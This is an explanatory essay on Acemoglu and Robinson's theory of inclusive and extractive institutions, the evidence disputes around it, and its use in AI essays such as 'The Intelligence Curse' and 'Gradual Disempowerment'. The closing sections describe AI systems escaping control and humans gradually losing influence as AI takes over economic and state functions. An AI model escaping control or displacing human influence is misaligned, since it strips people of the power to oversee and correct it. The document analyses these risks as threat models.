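# Inclusive and Extractive Institutions in Arguments about AI and Concentrated Power

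## What do Acemoglu and Robinson mean by inclusive and extractive institutions?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use the terms inclusive and extractive institutions to explain why some countries are rich and others poor. Inclusive institutions spread power and opportunity widely, while extractive institutions concentrate both in the hands of an elite, the group that controls the state or the main sources of income. Their book *Why Nations Fail* (2012) brought the theory to general readers, and in 2024 they shared the Nobel prize in economics with their co-author Simon Johnson for the research behind it. Some writers on artificial intelligence now make a related argument, that states serve their citizens largely because they need them, and that AI able to replace human labor would remove that need. How far Acemoglu and Robinson's theory supports this argument depends on its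 claims about power, technology and work.

### Nogales, Korea and the four types

Acemoglu and Robinson open with Nogales, a city divided by a border fence. When they wrote, average household income was about $30,000 a year on the Arizona side and about a third of that on the Mexican side. The two populations share ancestors, food and climate, so they attribute the gap to the border. To the north, people could choose their occupations, stay in school and vote out politicians who failed them. To the south, opening a business required a series of permits and bribes, and a single party had held power until 2000.

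Korea shows the contrast more sharply because it was divided within living memory. Johnson (2025) notes in his *Nobel Lecture* that North and South had roughly similar incomes in 1945. Income per head in the South has risen from below 10 percent of the US level in 1960 to over 70 percent, while most people in the North remain very poor.

Both cases rest on a distinction between economic and political rules. Inclusive economic institutions protect property and enforce contracts for most people, and let them choose their work and enter markets. They also require public services, such as roads and schools, and courts that treat people alike. Extractive economic institutions have the opposite properties and move income from most people to a small group.

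The words "most people" are an important part of the definition. In Barbados in 1680, about 39,000 of the island's 60,000 inhabitants were enslaved. The big sugar planters had strong property rights, and 29 of the 40 judges and justices of the peace were large planters. Barbados also had markets, including one in enslaved people. Acemoglu and Robinson treat it as a leading example of extraction because the majority did not own even their own labor.

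Acemoglu and Robinson call political institutions inclusive when power is spread broadly and the state is strong enough to enforce the law. If either condition fails, they call the institutions extractive. They require a strong state because someone has to stop theft and enforce contracts. In Somalia, rival clans hold each other in check, so power is widely spread, but no one can guarantee even basic security. If one clan tried to build a central state, the others would resist with arms because they would expect to lose by it.

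The label "extractive" therefore covers both North Korea, where a single family holds all the power, and Somalia, where nobody has enough power to uphold the law. In most of the book's cases, power is concentrated. Acemoglu and Robinson returned to the balance between state and society in a later book, *The Narrow Corridor*. As Jesper Roine summarizes it in his *Introduction* to a Swedish edition of their work, a state strong enough to uphold the law is also strong enough to oppress, and only an organized and active society can restrain it.

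### How power and wealth feed each other

In his *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) describes the mechanism as a loop from one period to the next. A country's political institutions and its distribution of resources both change slowly. Political institutions determine who has formal power, for instance a monarch or an elected majority, while resources determine who has power in practice, meaning who can organize, sway legislators or threaten violence. Together, the two kinds of power determine the economic rules. These rules shape how much people invest and invent, and therefore how much the economy produces and who gets it. The new distribution of resources, along with whatever political institutions the powerful have kept or rewritten, then determines who has power in the next period.

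The old Kingdom of Kongo illustrates the middle of the loop. Its farmers learned of the plow from Europeans but mostly didn't use it, because the king and his nobles could seize any surplus. Many farmers moved their villages away from the roads to escape plunder and slave traders. The king could pay for a standing army of 5,000, including 500 musketeers.

Acemoglu and Robinson call this a vicious circle, because rulers use the wealth they extract to fund the force that lets them keep extracting it. Overthrowing the rulers often fails to break the circle, because the newcomers inherit a state with few limits on its power and benefit from keeping it that way. In the virtuous circle, broad political power makes it hard for any group to rig the economy, and a fairer economy leaves more people with the means to defend their rights. Acemoglu and Robinson regard combinations of inclusive and extractive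 institutions as unstable. For example, a narrow elite that rules over an open economy will either turn the economy to its own benefit or be challenged by new groups that grow strong in it.

### Why rulers turn down growth

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a dictator may oppose economic growth, even though a richer country would offer more to take. Growth brings creative destruction, in which new firms, skills and fortunes replace old ones as technology advances, and this can leave a ruler poorer or weaker even as the country gains. Acemoglu (2011), in lecture slides also titled *Why Nations Fail*, separates economic losers, whose incomes fall, from political losers, whose hold on power weakens, and treats the political losers as an especially serious barrier to growth.

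The historical evidence for this motive is uneven. In 1589 an English priest, William Lee, built a knitting machine, and Elizabeth I refused him a patent, saying it would make beggars of her subjects. Acemoglu and Robinson infer that she feared unrest and the loss of her own power, though the words they quote concern only the livelihoods of the poor. Francis I of Austria provides much stronger evidence. He banned new factories in Vienna in 1802 and turned down a northern railway "lest the revolution might come into the country."

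In *Modeling Inefficient Institutions*, Acemoglu (2006) models an elite and a middle class that both run businesses and hire from the same pool of workers. The elite sets the taxes, and it may tax the middle class to raise revenue, to stop competing employers from bidding up wages, or to keep potential rivals too poor to challenge it. An elite that wants revenue prefers the middle class to use the best technology, because that leaves more to tax, but an elite that wants cheap labor or political safety may block the same technology. Whether an extractive ruler opposes progress therefore depends on where the ruler's income comes from and who might threaten the ruler's power.

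Even a reform that the elite would like can fail. Acemoglu's slides describe a model, built with Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, in which the elite prefers constitutional monarchy to absolutism, and absolutism to democracy. But constitutional monarchy gives decisive power to the middle class, which would then move to full democracy. A short-sighted elite adopts constitutional monarchy and ends up with democracy, the outcome it likes least, while a far-sighted elite foresees this and keeps absolutism.

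### England opens, Venice closes

Powerful people can use their wealth to keep power and their power to block change. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that countries can escape this cycle at critical junctures, which are large shocks, such as a plague or a new trade route, that upset the existing balance. What happens next depends on small differences between countries that have built up over time, and partly on luck.

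In 1588 England and Spain both had fairly absolute monarchs, each in dispute with an assembly. The Spanish crown had American silver, but Elizabeth had to ask Parliament for taxes and make concessions in return. When Atlantic trade took off after 1600, the Spanish crown controlled its share, while in England the trade enriched a large group of merchants with few ties to the king. They mostly backed Parliament in the civil war of the 1640s, and backed it again in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William of Orange and took control of policy.

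This was a long way from democracy, since fewer than 2 percent of the population could vote in the eighteenth century. But anybody could petition Parliament, and petitions worked. Independent traders and their allies sent in 135 of them against the Royal African Company, which held a royal monopoly, and by 1698 the monopoly was gone. The new openness had limits, since these traders had fought to enter the slave trade. The state also grew stronger. Parliament had refused to fund a powerful state while the king ran it, but agreed to once Parliament was in charge. The staff who collected excise taxes rose from 1,211 in 1690 to 4,800 in 1780. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that secure property and open entry then gave inventors such as James Watt the incentive to start the Industrial Revolution. They do not treat any of this as inevitable, since a rather similar coalition had won the civil war and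 the result was Oliver Cromwell's dictatorship.

Venice moved in the opposite direction, from inclusive institutions toward extractive ones. Its early wealth owed much to the *commenda*, a contract in which one partner put up most or all of the money for a trading voyage and the other, often young and poor, sailed with the goods for a share of the profit. These contracts let new people rise quickly, and between 65 and 81 percent of the names in surviving government documents from 960, 971 and 982 are new. Newcomers also cut into the profits of the established families and began to challenge their political power. From 1286 those families changed the rules for entry to the Great Council, the city's ruling body, and by 1315 an official register listed a closed, hereditary nobility. The council then banned the *commenda*, and the state took over long-distance trade for the nobles' benefit.

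Acemoglu and Robinson date the decline of Venice from this closure. Part of their evidence is that the city's population fell from 110,000 in 1330 to 100,000 in 1500, but this is weak support because the Black Death struck in between. The city also shrank between 1650 and 1800, while Europe's population grew rapidly. This is stronger evidence, though it came centuries after the closure.

### Growth that runs out

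In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, economies can grow under extractive institutions. An elite needs something to extract, and it can produce growth by moving people and capital into more productive work that it controls. Their main example is the Soviet Union. Stalin forced resources out of very inefficient farming and into industry, causing a famine that killed perhaps six million people, and national income grew by about 6 percent a year between 1928 and 1960. Much of the technology already existed in the West.

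By the 1970s Soviet growth had all but stopped. The easy gains from moving resources out of agriculture and into industry were over, and the system gave people little reason to invent anything. Factory managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets. Trying a new method took resources away from current production and put the bonus at risk, while beating the target meant a higher target next time. A 1940 law made twenty minutes' unauthorized absence a crime, but the threat of prison cannot make people inventive. The Soviet Union did innovate in weapons and spaceflight, where the state spent heavily and rewarded results. Acemoglu and Robinson's claim is therefore about innovation across a whole economy, and an extractive state can still lead in a few fields it prioritizes.

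Economies can also grow under extractive politics when a ruler feels secure enough to allow fairly inclusive economic rules. South Korea grew this way under General Park Chung-Hee, who took power in a coup in 1961, and became a democracy only later. Acemoglu and Robinson place China's growth partly in this category and predict that it will run out unless political power spreads. Ben Kuhn, in an online review of the book, objects that they offer no way to tell how long extractive politics and inclusive economic rules can coexist. Without a time limit, they can always treat continued growth in China as a delay instead of a counterexample.

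### Elites that needed workers

In most of the history the book covers, the elite's problem was getting people to work for them. Spanish settlers founded Buenos Aires in the 1530s on good land in a mild climate, but soon abandoned it because the local hunter-gatherers would neither feed them nor work for them. They moved to what is now Paraguay, where the Guaraní already farmed and had a system of tribute and forced labor. The settlers put themselves at the top of that system.

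Elsewhere in the Americas, the Spanish used the *encomienda*, a grant of indigenous people to a colonist, who could demand tribute and labor from them. To work the silver mines at Potosí, in modern Bolivia, the viceroy Francisco de Toledo revived an Inca labor draft, the *mita*. He moved almost the entire indigenous population into new towns and required one-seventh of the men in an area of about 200,000 square miles to work in the mines. The system lasted until 1825. Spain coerced the miners because it needed their labor to get the silver, and its dependence on them gave them no say.

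The Virginia Company tried something similar on its own English settlers, threatening them with death if they ran away to live with the indigenous people. The attempt failed, and in 1618 the company began giving settlers land, followed a year later by an assembly. Acemoglu explains the difference partly by the open frontier, which gave settlers somewhere to go, and partly by the authorities' reluctance to treat Europeans as harshly as they treated indigenous people. He and his co-authors based their statistical study of settler mortality on the same reasoning.

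The clearest test is the Black Death, which killed about half the population of England after 1348 and a similar share elsewhere in Europe. Most peasants at the time were serfs, who owed their lords unpaid work and could not leave without permission. The plague left the lords with too few of them. At Eynsham Abbey in Oxfordshire, the surviving tenants threatened to leave unless the abbot reduced their fines and unpaid labor, and he gave in. The English elite resisted with the Statute of Laborers of 1351, through which they tried to hold wages at their level before the plague and imprison workers who left an employer early. The government crushed the Peasants' Revolt of 1381 but afterward gave up enforcing the statute. Wages rose and serfdom gradually disappeared.

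East of the Elbe, the same shortage led to what historians call the Second Serfdom. Landlords there were somewhat better organized and held larger estates, and the towns were smaller and weaker. When western Europe began buying large amounts of eastern grain after 1500, the landlords met the demand by tightening their control over the workers who grew it. In Mecklenburg, in northern Germany, workers owed a few days of unpaid labor a year in 1500, one day a week by 1550 and three days a week by 1600.

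Acemoglu explains the split by two opposing effects. Scarce workers are harder to coerce because they can leave for another lord or a nearby town. But scarcity also raises the price of what they produce, which makes coercing them more profitable. Which effect is stronger depends on how developed the towns are and how much prices rise. Lords on both sides of the Elbe needed their peasants more after the plague than before it, but the peasants gained only where they could leave or fight.

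## How strong is the evidence for the theory?

Acemoglu and Robinson chose the cases in their book, so Nogales, Venice and the lands east of the Elbe can illustrate their theory but cannot test it. In 2001, eleven years before the book, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson published the best-known statistical test, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, which compared 64 former European colonies to estimate how much institutions affect income.

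### Settler deaths as a natural experiment

"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" measured institutions with a score from 0 to 10 for how safe investors' property was from seizure by the government. Countries with higher scores are richer on average, but secure property may not be the reason. Rich countries can afford better courts, some third factor might improve both courts and incomes, and the experts who assign the scores may rate a country more highly because it is rich.

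If colonies had been assigned their institutions at random, later differences in income would show the effect of those institutions. Because they weren't, economists look for an instrument, something close to random that influences institutions without affecting income in any other way. Acemoglu and his co-authors used the death rates that early European settlers faced. Few Europeans settled where malaria and yellow fever killed most newcomers, and the colonial powers set up states there to extract wealth. In colonies where Europeans survived, they settled in large numbers and demanded the rights they had at home. In 1785, for instance, a British committee rejected an island up the Gambia River as too deadly even for convicts, who were sent to Australia instead. Both kinds of institutions tended to outlast independence.

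The method fails if the same diseases also keep countries poor today in ways that don't involve institutions. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that adults who grew up with these diseases had mostly acquired immunity. British soldiers in Bengal and Madras died at rates of 70 to 170 per thousand a year. Local soldiers in the same army died at rates of 11 and 13, which was lower than the rate for British troops in Britain.

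Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson found that one extra point on the property score multiplies income per head by about two and a half (a coefficient of 0.94 on the logarithm of income, with a standard error of 0.16). By this estimate, raising Nigeria's score to Chile's would multiply Nigeria's income by up to seven in the long run. Chile was actually over eleven times as rich. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2000), they attributed about three-quarters of the income differences across former colonies to institutions. The 0.94 coefficient falls to 0.58 when African countries are excluded, and the effect is no longer statistically significant among African countries alone.

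The estimate is puzzlingly large. A plain comparison of scores and incomes gives a coefficient of 0.52. If wealth also improves institutions, that figure should be too high and the instrument should lower it, but the instrument nearly doubles it. In *Contemporary Governance & Contemporary Prosperity & Past Settler Colonialism & Its Ilk* (April 2026), the economist Brad DeLong calls the paper "both incredibly strong and incredibly weak." He argues that its method hides an uncomfortable choice: either prosperity makes governance worse, which contradicts what historians and political scientists know, or settler deaths in the seventeenth century measure modern institutions better than today's experts do.

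Acemoglu and colleagues had in effect chosen the second answer in 2001, arguing that any single score captures only part of the institutions that matter and that this error pulls the plain estimate down. As a check, they replaced settler mortality with a second index of institutions, which corrects for errors in the first index but not for the influence of wealth, and got an estimate of 0.87. Measurement error is therefore a plausible reason why the plain estimate is lower than the 0.94 obtained with settler mortality. But settler mortality might also affect income through something other than institutions, in which case the 0.94 would include that effect too.

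### The dispute over the death rates

The economist David Albouy went back to the historical sources and found that only 28 of the 64 countries had a death rate from within their own borders (Albouy 2012, a comment on *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*). Acemoglu and his co-authors had assigned the other 36 a rate from somewhere else, assuming that disease conditions were similar.

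Some of these assignments are hard to defend. French campaigns in what is now western Mali supplied the rates for seven countries, including Angola and Uganda. Mali's own rate of 2,940 deaths per thousand comes from a yellow fever epidemic that killed about half of a French force in two months. The researchers converted those deaths to a yearly rate, which can exceed 1,000 because it assumes that a new soldier replaces each one who dies. The rates for 16 Latin American countries are based on the deaths of 19 bishops, with the bishops' death rate multiplied by 4.25 to match that of French soldiers fighting in Mexico.

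Albouy also points out that soldiers on campaign die of disease far more often than soldiers in barracks, and that campaign rates appear in the data more often for poor countries with insecure property. When he dropped the 36 borrowed rates and adjusted for whether the remaining rates came from campaigns, the link between settler mortality and institutions nearly disappeared.

In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, a reply published alongside Albouy's comment, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) object that he discarded almost 60 percent of their sample, although nineteenth-century armies, doctors and life insurers recorded a great deal about European deaths abroad. They also say he misclassified at least ten campaigns. Their main remedy is to cap every death rate at 250 per thousand, the highest figure a leading authority of the time gave for the deadliest regions. Few people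 would settle anywhere with a one-in-four chance of dying in the first year, so higher rates should make little difference to settlement. With the cap, the link reappears even among the 28 countries with their own data, though it is less secure there if they also accept Albouy's list of campaigns.

The cap limits the influence of extreme figures such as Mali's, but it cannot make up for missing local records. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), the Nobel committee calls the mortality data "sometimes sketchy" but notes that the core results survive both the cap and the removal of Africa, the focus of much of the dispute.

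### Schooling or institutions?

Even if the data on settler death rates were perfect, settlers may have brought more than institutions. Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues (2004) argue in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* that settlers brought human capital, meaning education and skills. They found that settler mortality is even more closely related to schooling than to institutions, and that schooling predicts growth better than institutions do. In their view, poor countries escape poverty through good policies, often under dictators, and improve their political institutions later.

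"Do Institutions Cause Growth?" uses Korea, one of Acemoglu and Robinson's main examples, to argue that growth can come before limits on executive power. Both Koreas were dictatorships between 1950 and 1980. On a scale of limits on the executive from 1 (weakest) to 7 (strongest), the North averaged 1.71 and the South 2.16. Yet by 1980 income per head was $1,589 in the South and $768 in the North, and the South became a democracy only afterward. Acemoglu and Robinson can reply that the South already had fairly inclusive economic institutions, but those came from its dictators' choices, not from limits on their power.

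Glaeser and colleagues make a similar objection to the scores themselves, which record what rulers did. A ruler who could seize property but chooses not to can score as well as one whom the law prevents from doing so. In 1984 the ten countries with the lowest risk of expropriation included Singapore and the Soviet Union. Between 1982 and 1997 Iran's score rose from 1 to 9, though Glaeser and colleagues know of no significant new constraint on its leaders. This matters for the argument about AI because a ruler who is restrained only by choice can later change course.

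In response to the point about schooling, Acemoglu, Gallego and Robinson (2014), in *Institutions, Human Capital, and Development*, show that in the Americas, colonists in extractive colonies were on average better educated than those in other colonies. They argue that the United States has more schooling than Peru or Mexico today because its institutions supported mass education. They also use Protestant missionary activity as a separate instrument for schooling, since missionaries founded schools partly so that people could read the Bible. When institutions are left out of the analysis, an extra year of average schooling seems to raise a country's income per head by 25 to 35 percent. This is suspiciously large, since an extra year raises an individual's earnings by only 6 to 10 percent. When they account for institutions, the effect of schooling often falls to about the size of the effect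 on individual earnings, while the effect of institutions remains large.

On the scores, Acemoglu (2025) accepts in *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity* that broad indices are open to criticism, but says that most of them agree closely and seem to measure something in common. This reply is weaker because the indices could also agree if they all recorded rulers' choices.

The Nobel committee finds it very hard to separate the effect of schooling from the effect of institutions that promote schooling, and advises taking the estimate "with a grain of salt." It still concludes that the institutions the colonizers set up are a key reason why some former colonies are richer than others.

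### Geography and the reversal of fortune

In Harvard Magazine's *Nations fail due to institutional corruption, not geography, says James Robinson*, Robinson recalls that the 2001 paper was partly a response to a "geography theory" that he and Acemoglu found "sort of preposterous." They had in mind Jared Diamond, whose *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) traces the success of societies to their physical environments.

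*Reversal of Fortune* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2002) found that former colonies that were richer in 1500 tend to be poorer today. This is evidence against the view that climate and location determine prosperity. If they did, the places that were rich in 1500 should still be rich. The lands of the Mughal, Aztec and Inca empires were among the richest in 1500 and are now much poorer than the United States, Canada or Australia. Because income data from 1500 are lacking, the paper uses the share of people living in towns, for 41 former colonies, and population density, for 91. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calculates that an extra five percentage points of urban population in 1500 goes with about a third less income per head five centuries later.

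Acemoglu and colleagues again attribute the reversal to institutions. In densely populated places, Europeans could force people to work in mines and plantations or take over existing taxes and tribute, while sparsely populated places had room for European settlers. The reversal occurred mainly in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when industrialization benefited countries where many people could invest. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that the reversal concerns places rather than peoples, since much of the native population of North America and Australasia did not survive colonization.

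However, the figures for 1500 are uncertain. *The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2010) uses an alternative measure of urbanization that covers more places and finds a positive but statistically insignificant correlation between early and modern income. It also argues that the population density figures do not properly measure how many people lived on arable land.

Even if the reversal is real, geography remains part of the explanation, because disease and population density are central to Acemoglu and his co-authors' own account. The dispute is over whether geography still affects income directly. In their 2001 data, distance from the equator and location in Africa had no significant effect after they accounted for institutions. The economist Jeffrey Sachs, working with John McArthur, found that geography and health did play a role in a sample that included Britain and France.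 Acemoglu and his co-authors replied that the effect disappeared without those two countries, which had never been colonies of the kind they were studying.

The same argument resumed when *Why Nations Fail* came out. Diamond granted that institutions provide "perhaps" 50 percent of the explanation for differences in national prosperity, as Acemoglu and Robinson note in a letter to The New York Review of Books. Devpolicy's *Note* (2012) quotes Sachs's complaint that Acemoglu and Robinson are like doctors who treat many illnesses with "only one diagnosis." Sachs (2012), in *Reply to Acemoglu and Robinson's Response to my Book Review*, reproduces their answer that a framework with 17 hugely important factors "is no framework at all." A simple theory is easier to test, but that does not make it true. Neither Diamond's half nor the earlier three-quarters is a precise measurement.

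### Are the categories too broad?

Kuhn's objection about China is one case of a wider worry that a theory with so few categories can fit every outcome. The anonymous economist who wrote Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* concludes that the thesis, even if correct, is "much less interesting and useful than it appears." Acemoglu and colleagues conceded part of this in 2001, writing that they had treated institutions largely as a "black box." They could estimate the gain from making property more secure but could not say which reforms would do so.

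Studies of particular institutions are less open to this objection. Melissa Dell, for example, compared places on either side of the boundary of the area subject to the *mita*, a forced labor draft for the Andean mines. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, she found that household consumption was 25 percent lower inside the boundary, long after the draft had ended. Her study concerns one identifiable practice, and the result could have come out the other way.

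Recent work also casts doubt on the idea that rich countries share one set of institutions. *Historical Government* (Heldring 2025) compares how countries recruit and protect their civil servants. Among the richest quarter of countries, Germany, France, Italy, Japan and Korea rely heavily on entrance exams and secure tenure, while the Nordic countries rely on them much less. The poorest quarter divides in a similar way. The United States and England introduced their main civil service reforms well after their economies had begun to grow. Bureaucracy is only one part of what Acemoglu and Robinson mean by institutions, so these findings do not refute their theory, but they are a reason not to assume that the institutions rich countries have today made them rich.

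### China since 2012

China is the hardest case for the theory. Acemoglu and Robinson expected its growth to run out unless political power spread, but power has become more concentrated since 2012, and China abolished presidential term limits in 2018. Official annual growth slowed from nearly 8 percent in 2012 to about 5 percent in 2024, yet income per head almost doubled, and Chinese firms took the lead in electric cars, batteries and solar panels. The slowdown fits the prediction, but growth also usually slows as a poor country catches up with richer ones. The theory allows for success in a few industries that the state prioritizes, though this exception becomes less convincing as the number of those industries grows.

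The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang argues in *How China Escaped the Poverty Trap* (2016) that markets and institutions developed together. The central government set broad goals and local officials improvised, using personal connections and other seemingly weak institutions to attract investors. More formal rules came later, once there were markets to protect. In *China's Gilded Age* (2020), she adds that corruption shifted from theft toward "access money," which businesses pay to officials for valuable privileges. This gave officials a stake in growth but also led to inequality and financial risk. If she is right, a country can begin to grow with institutions that Acemoglu and Robinson would consider poor, and build better ones as it gets richer.

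Acemoglu and Robinson attribute China's growth under authoritarian rule to reforms after 1978 that made its economic institutions more inclusive, and to its ability to adopt technology that already existed elsewhere. After winning the Nobel prize in 2024, Acemoglu told reporters that China's heavy investment in AI and electric cars posed something of a challenge to this view, but he still expected authoritarian states to find lasting innovation harder. China's record has weakened that prediction but has not refuted it, because the prediction has no time limit.

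### Does democracy raise income?

In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and Robinson estimated the average effect of democracy on income, using data from 175 countries between 1960 and 2010. Countries often become democratic after an economic slump, so comparing income before and after could make an ordinary recovery look like a benefit of democracy. The researchers therefore adjusted for each country's recent economic performance. They found that 25 years after a country becomes democratic, its income per head is about 20 percent higher than it would have been otherwise. Using waves of democratization in neighboring countries as an instrument gave similar results.

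This is a substantial gain, but it is less than one percentage point of growth a year. It is far smaller than the sevenfold difference that the 2001 estimate implies between Nigeria and Chile, though that estimate covers property rights and other institutions that may take generations to have their full effect. A gain of this size also allows for many individual exceptions. Glaeser and colleagues point out that growth rates since 1960 have varied widely among poor countries under dictators.

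### What makes institutions change?

These studies mostly estimate how institutions affect income. The argument about AI depends on the reverse effect, that a fall in the economic value of human labor would change institutions. Even a perfect estimate of the income gain from good institutions would not show whether they can survive such a fall.

The colonial evidence gives some reason to expect institutions to last. Those that malaria and yellow fever had helped to shape persisted after doctors began to control the diseases in the late nineteenth century. But Acemoglu attributes such persistence to groups that benefit from existing institutions and use their power to keep them. If AI took away the source of a group's power, the group could become less able to protect those institutions. He also argues that small initial differences can have large effects in periods of disruption, among which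 he counts colonialism, industrialization and the present, when people are making decisions about AI.

In *Government, geography and growth*, Sachs objects that authoritarian elites are not always hostile to progress, and that foreign threats have often pushed them into reform, as in Prussia after Napoleon defeated it in 1806. On domestic causes, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports strong evidence that democratic reforms follow temporary economic downturns and are more likely after mass protest. That evidence is about how excluded people gain power, and is much less useful for judging how people who already have power might lose it.

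## What do writers on AI take from these ideas?

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that most people's power rests on their work. They try to explain how people could lose that power if AI makes their work worthless.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine begin by arguing that powerful actors, their term for states, companies and other large organizations, invest in ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten an organization's hold on power, through votes or revolt. A state that taxes its citizens' work earns more when they are productive, so it builds schools and roads, runs reliable courts and keeps markets competitive. Citizens then have more money and freedom to press their demands. Companies respond to the same incentive. Silicon Valley firms badly needed programmers, so they offered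 them free meals and did their laundry.

Labor-replacing AI, meaning AI and robotics that do nearly all paid tasks better or more cheaply than people, would end the financial return. Drago and Laine expect it to replace workers in each company from the bottom up. They imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's job faster and better for $10,000 a year. Most firms would stop hiring beginners, and many would wait for a recession before laying people off. Later systems would replace managers, and firms that held back would lose out to rivals that didn't. Regulation, unions and high costs could slow this.

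Drago and Laine argue that once AI does the work, a state gains no revenue by educating workers. It can tax the companies that build and use AI, and they expect it to spend its money where that revenue comes from. They call this lost incentive to invest in people the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the claim that oil or mineral wealth tends to leave countries worse off. In their view, the state would no longer have a reason to fund schools, even though some parents will still want human teachers for their children. Companies would not need ordinary people as customers either, because owners of land, energy, computing power and robots could trade with one another.

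A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income. Drago and Laine doubt that many governments would, partly because a country that did so might fall behind its rivals. They also cite *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes every large reduction in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemic.

The argument is weakest where it infers that governments will spend less on people who bring in less revenue. Democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, who bring in little revenue but vote. The curse therefore requires people to lose their political power as well as their economic value. Drago and Laine argue that people without incomes struggle to make demands, and that AI surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless. Both points apply more clearly to autocracies than to countries with working elections, and Drago and Laine themselves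 think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse.

### A warning sign in state budgets

Drago and Laine propose looking at government revenue to tell whether the curse has begun. In 2022 corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If AI companies come to provide similar shares of revenue in other countries, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse has begun.

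By their own figures, Norway and Congo depend on resources to a similar degree, yet Norwegians are among the richest people in the world and most Congolese live in extreme poverty. The revenue-share test measures how far a state could manage without taxing its people's work, but it doesn't predict how the state will treat them.

The corporate tax figure is also a rough measure of dependence on AI, because it rises when banks or drug companies have a good year or when a government cuts income tax. A growing share of revenue from AI companies, together with a shrinking share from wages, would be better evidence. Even then, revenue would shift toward this warning sign if a government did what its citizens wanted and taxed AI companies heavily to support them.

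Drago and Laine suggest a way to avoid this. Each person would have AI agents closely fitted to their own judgment and knowledge, the agents would earn money for them, and the state would tax that income. Revenue would then still depend on ordinary people, at least formally. Their bargaining power would depend on whether the agents could earn the money without them.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Position*, the conference version of a paper better known as "Gradual Disempowerment," Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish explicit from implicit human control over large systems. People exercise explicit control through voting and consumer choice, for example. They also have implicit control, because economies, cultures and states can't function without human participation and so have to serve human needs to some extent.

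States depend on workers to pay taxes, soldiers and police to carry out orders, and officials and judges to apply the law. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials and judges can resist a government that abuses the law. Kulveit and his co-authors think this dependence does more than voting to keep states responsive. If AI systems supplied the revenue, staffed the security forces and administered the law, elections could continue while the state lost most of its practical reasons to respect the results.

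This differs from the intelligence curse in who ends up with power. Drago and Laine mostly describe states, companies and rich individuals that stop needing everyone else, while humans stay in charge at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues fear that all humans could lose their influence, including those nominally in charge. This could happen without a sudden AI takeover or an elite that plans to dispossess the public. Companies and governments could each hand more decisions to AI because it makes better ones, and the combined effect could be impossible to reverse.

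They also warn that losses in one area can weaken people in the others. Economic power shapes culture and politics, so people who lose their jobs may find it harder to win political protection. For this reason, they are wary of relying on the state to share out the gains from AI. Redistribution would replace wages from many employers with payments from the state alone, making people more dependent on it at a time when it relied less on them. The payments could still be generous, but citizens would have less power to insist on them.

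Much of the argument depends on the claim that states became responsive to people because they needed them. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, argues in an interview with Robert Wiblin that liberal democracy came from competitive pressure, not moral enlightenment. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies. Prussia's reforms after its defeat by Napoleon, which Sachs used against Acemoglu and Robinson, fit this account well. England fits it less well, because merchants and their allies limited the crown before Parliament built a stronger state. If Duvenaud is right, AI would remove the pressure that produced democracy. But if organized groups won democracy by force and bargaining, AI's effect would depend on whether such groups could still organize and still had something to withhold.

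### Keeping people needed

Drago and Laine first want to prolong the period in which powerful actors need people. They want companies to build AI that helps people work, instead of AI that works alone, and they want the technology spread widely through cheap open models, local computing and tools that small businesses can adapt. They also want better defenses against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control, partly because they expect a catastrophe to lead governments to centralize AI. To strengthen democracies, they call for campaign finance reform, faster courts and legislatures, and a ban on AI systems owning assets or sitting on company boards.

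They concede that helping people work alongside AI won't keep them competitive forever. For the period after that, they suggest a public wealth fund with stakes in highly automated companies, or a constitutional duty on governments to meet basic needs. Both measures depend on institutions continuing to serve people they no longer need, which is the problem the essays were meant to solve. The case for delay is that citizens would have more time to acquire property and write protections into law while they still had leverage.

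Kulveit and his co-authors put more weight on protecting human influence directly. They propose measuring how much influence people have over the economy, culture and the state, limiting AI's role in important decisions, and strengthening democratic processes, partly through AI delegates that represent people's interests. They also call for research on how to keep whole societies, and not only individual AI systems, aligned with human interests.

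### The debt to Acemoglu and Robinson

Neither text applies *Why Nations Fail*. Drago and Laine don't cite the book. They do cite two papers by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson in support of the resource curse, but neither paper tests it. One, from 2005, argues that institutions are the fundamental cause of long-run growth and describes the loop between power and wealth. The other, "Reversal of Fortune," measures early wealth by towns and population, not by natural resources.

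Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog at length on why some oil states neglect their people. Eibl and Hertog draw on formal models, including one from 2004 by Acemoglu, Robinson and Thierry Verdier, in which a small elite that does not need a domestic economy to enrich itself spends very little on welfare. They also cite Acemoglu and Robinson for the idea that such rulers may not want the modernization that welfare spending brings. This reasoning is close to the intelligence curse, and it is more relevant to Drago and Laine's argument than either of the papers in the footnote.

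The chapter on the social contract in *The Intelligence Curse* relies on other writers for the general claim that incentives shape societies. The historian Ian Morris argues that farming favored rigid hierarchies, while industry gave states a reason to want educated workers, efficient markets and a good deal of freedom. MacInnes and colleagues, in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), add competition between states. In their model, technology determines which kinds of society are possible, but only those that can compete with their rivals survive. A new technology can make kinder societies possible and still leave people worse off if the most competitive societies it allows are harsher.

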